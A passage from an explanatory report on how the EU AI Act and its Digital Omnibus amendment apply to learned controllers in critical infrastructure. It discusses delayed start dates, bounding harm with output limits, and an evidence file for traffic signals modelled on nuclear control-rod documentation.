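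These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for obligations as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses with the December 2027 date.

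Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin. Standards could turn a general duty such as robustness into specific tests. These might cover sudden commands, but the Act's general wording does not guarantee this.

The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market. In the 2024 text, a significant change in a system's design could end the grace period. A signal operator might therefore need to know whether retraining a policy, or widening its limit from 5 seconds to 15, counts as such a change. Widening the limit leaves the neural network unchanged, but it can triple the controller's largest correction.

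### What can an operator claim by pointing to a limit?

Building a limit into a controller is most useful as evidence of compliance when the rule itself sets a limit. Suppose a learned controller runs a Spanish solar plant and has a ramp limit built into its output. The owner can use output records alone to show that the plant stayed within the limit, so an inspector does not need to understand the neural network. Those records would not show that the plant keeps the voltage steady, because the outputs of plants that obey their limits can still rise and fall together.

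To claim that the harm is bounded, an operator would need something like the file the NRC expects. The table gives possible versions of the same items for a row of traffic signals run by learned controllers. None of these rules requires such a file for signals, but an operator can compile most of it from existing plans, road measurements and the worst-case calculation for a road between two junctions.

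| For control rods | For learned traffic signals |
|---|---|
| Expected rod patterns over a fuel cycle | Planned greens for each time of day |
| Allowable deviations, including stuck rods | δ at each junction, and the effect of a junction that fails |
| Largest effect of each rod at each position | Cars released per second of green, and spare room on each road |
| Fastest possible increase in reactivity | Shortest time in which each road can fill |
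| Experimental support for the rates used | Traffic counts and queue measurements on those roads |

Without the third and fifth rows, an operator knows what the signals may do but not what happens to the traffic. The file would also need updating whenever the road layout or the plans changed, for the reason the joint guidance gives about model drift.

Under the AI Act, a limit could matter even earlier, when a provider decides whether the controller is a safety component. Because traffic signals usually have separate equipment that prevents conflicting greens, a provider might argue that a controller which can only lengthen or shorten a green by 5 seconds cannot endanger anyone if it fails. That argument would also have to cover the queue that builds up over an hour. If the queue could block a fire station or back up onto a motorway, the limit on each correction would not be enough to show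 that a failure is harmless.

If the controller does count as high-risk, the provider can list the limit as one of its measures to reduce risk, but needs separate evidence for each of the other duties. For oversight, it could run a drill to measure how long staff take to notice a growing queue, and compare this with the time the road takes to fill. For testing, it could set a maximum queue in advance and run the signals with neighbours that fail or sit at the edge of their range. For the safe state, it would have to show that the fallback works when the road is already nearly full.
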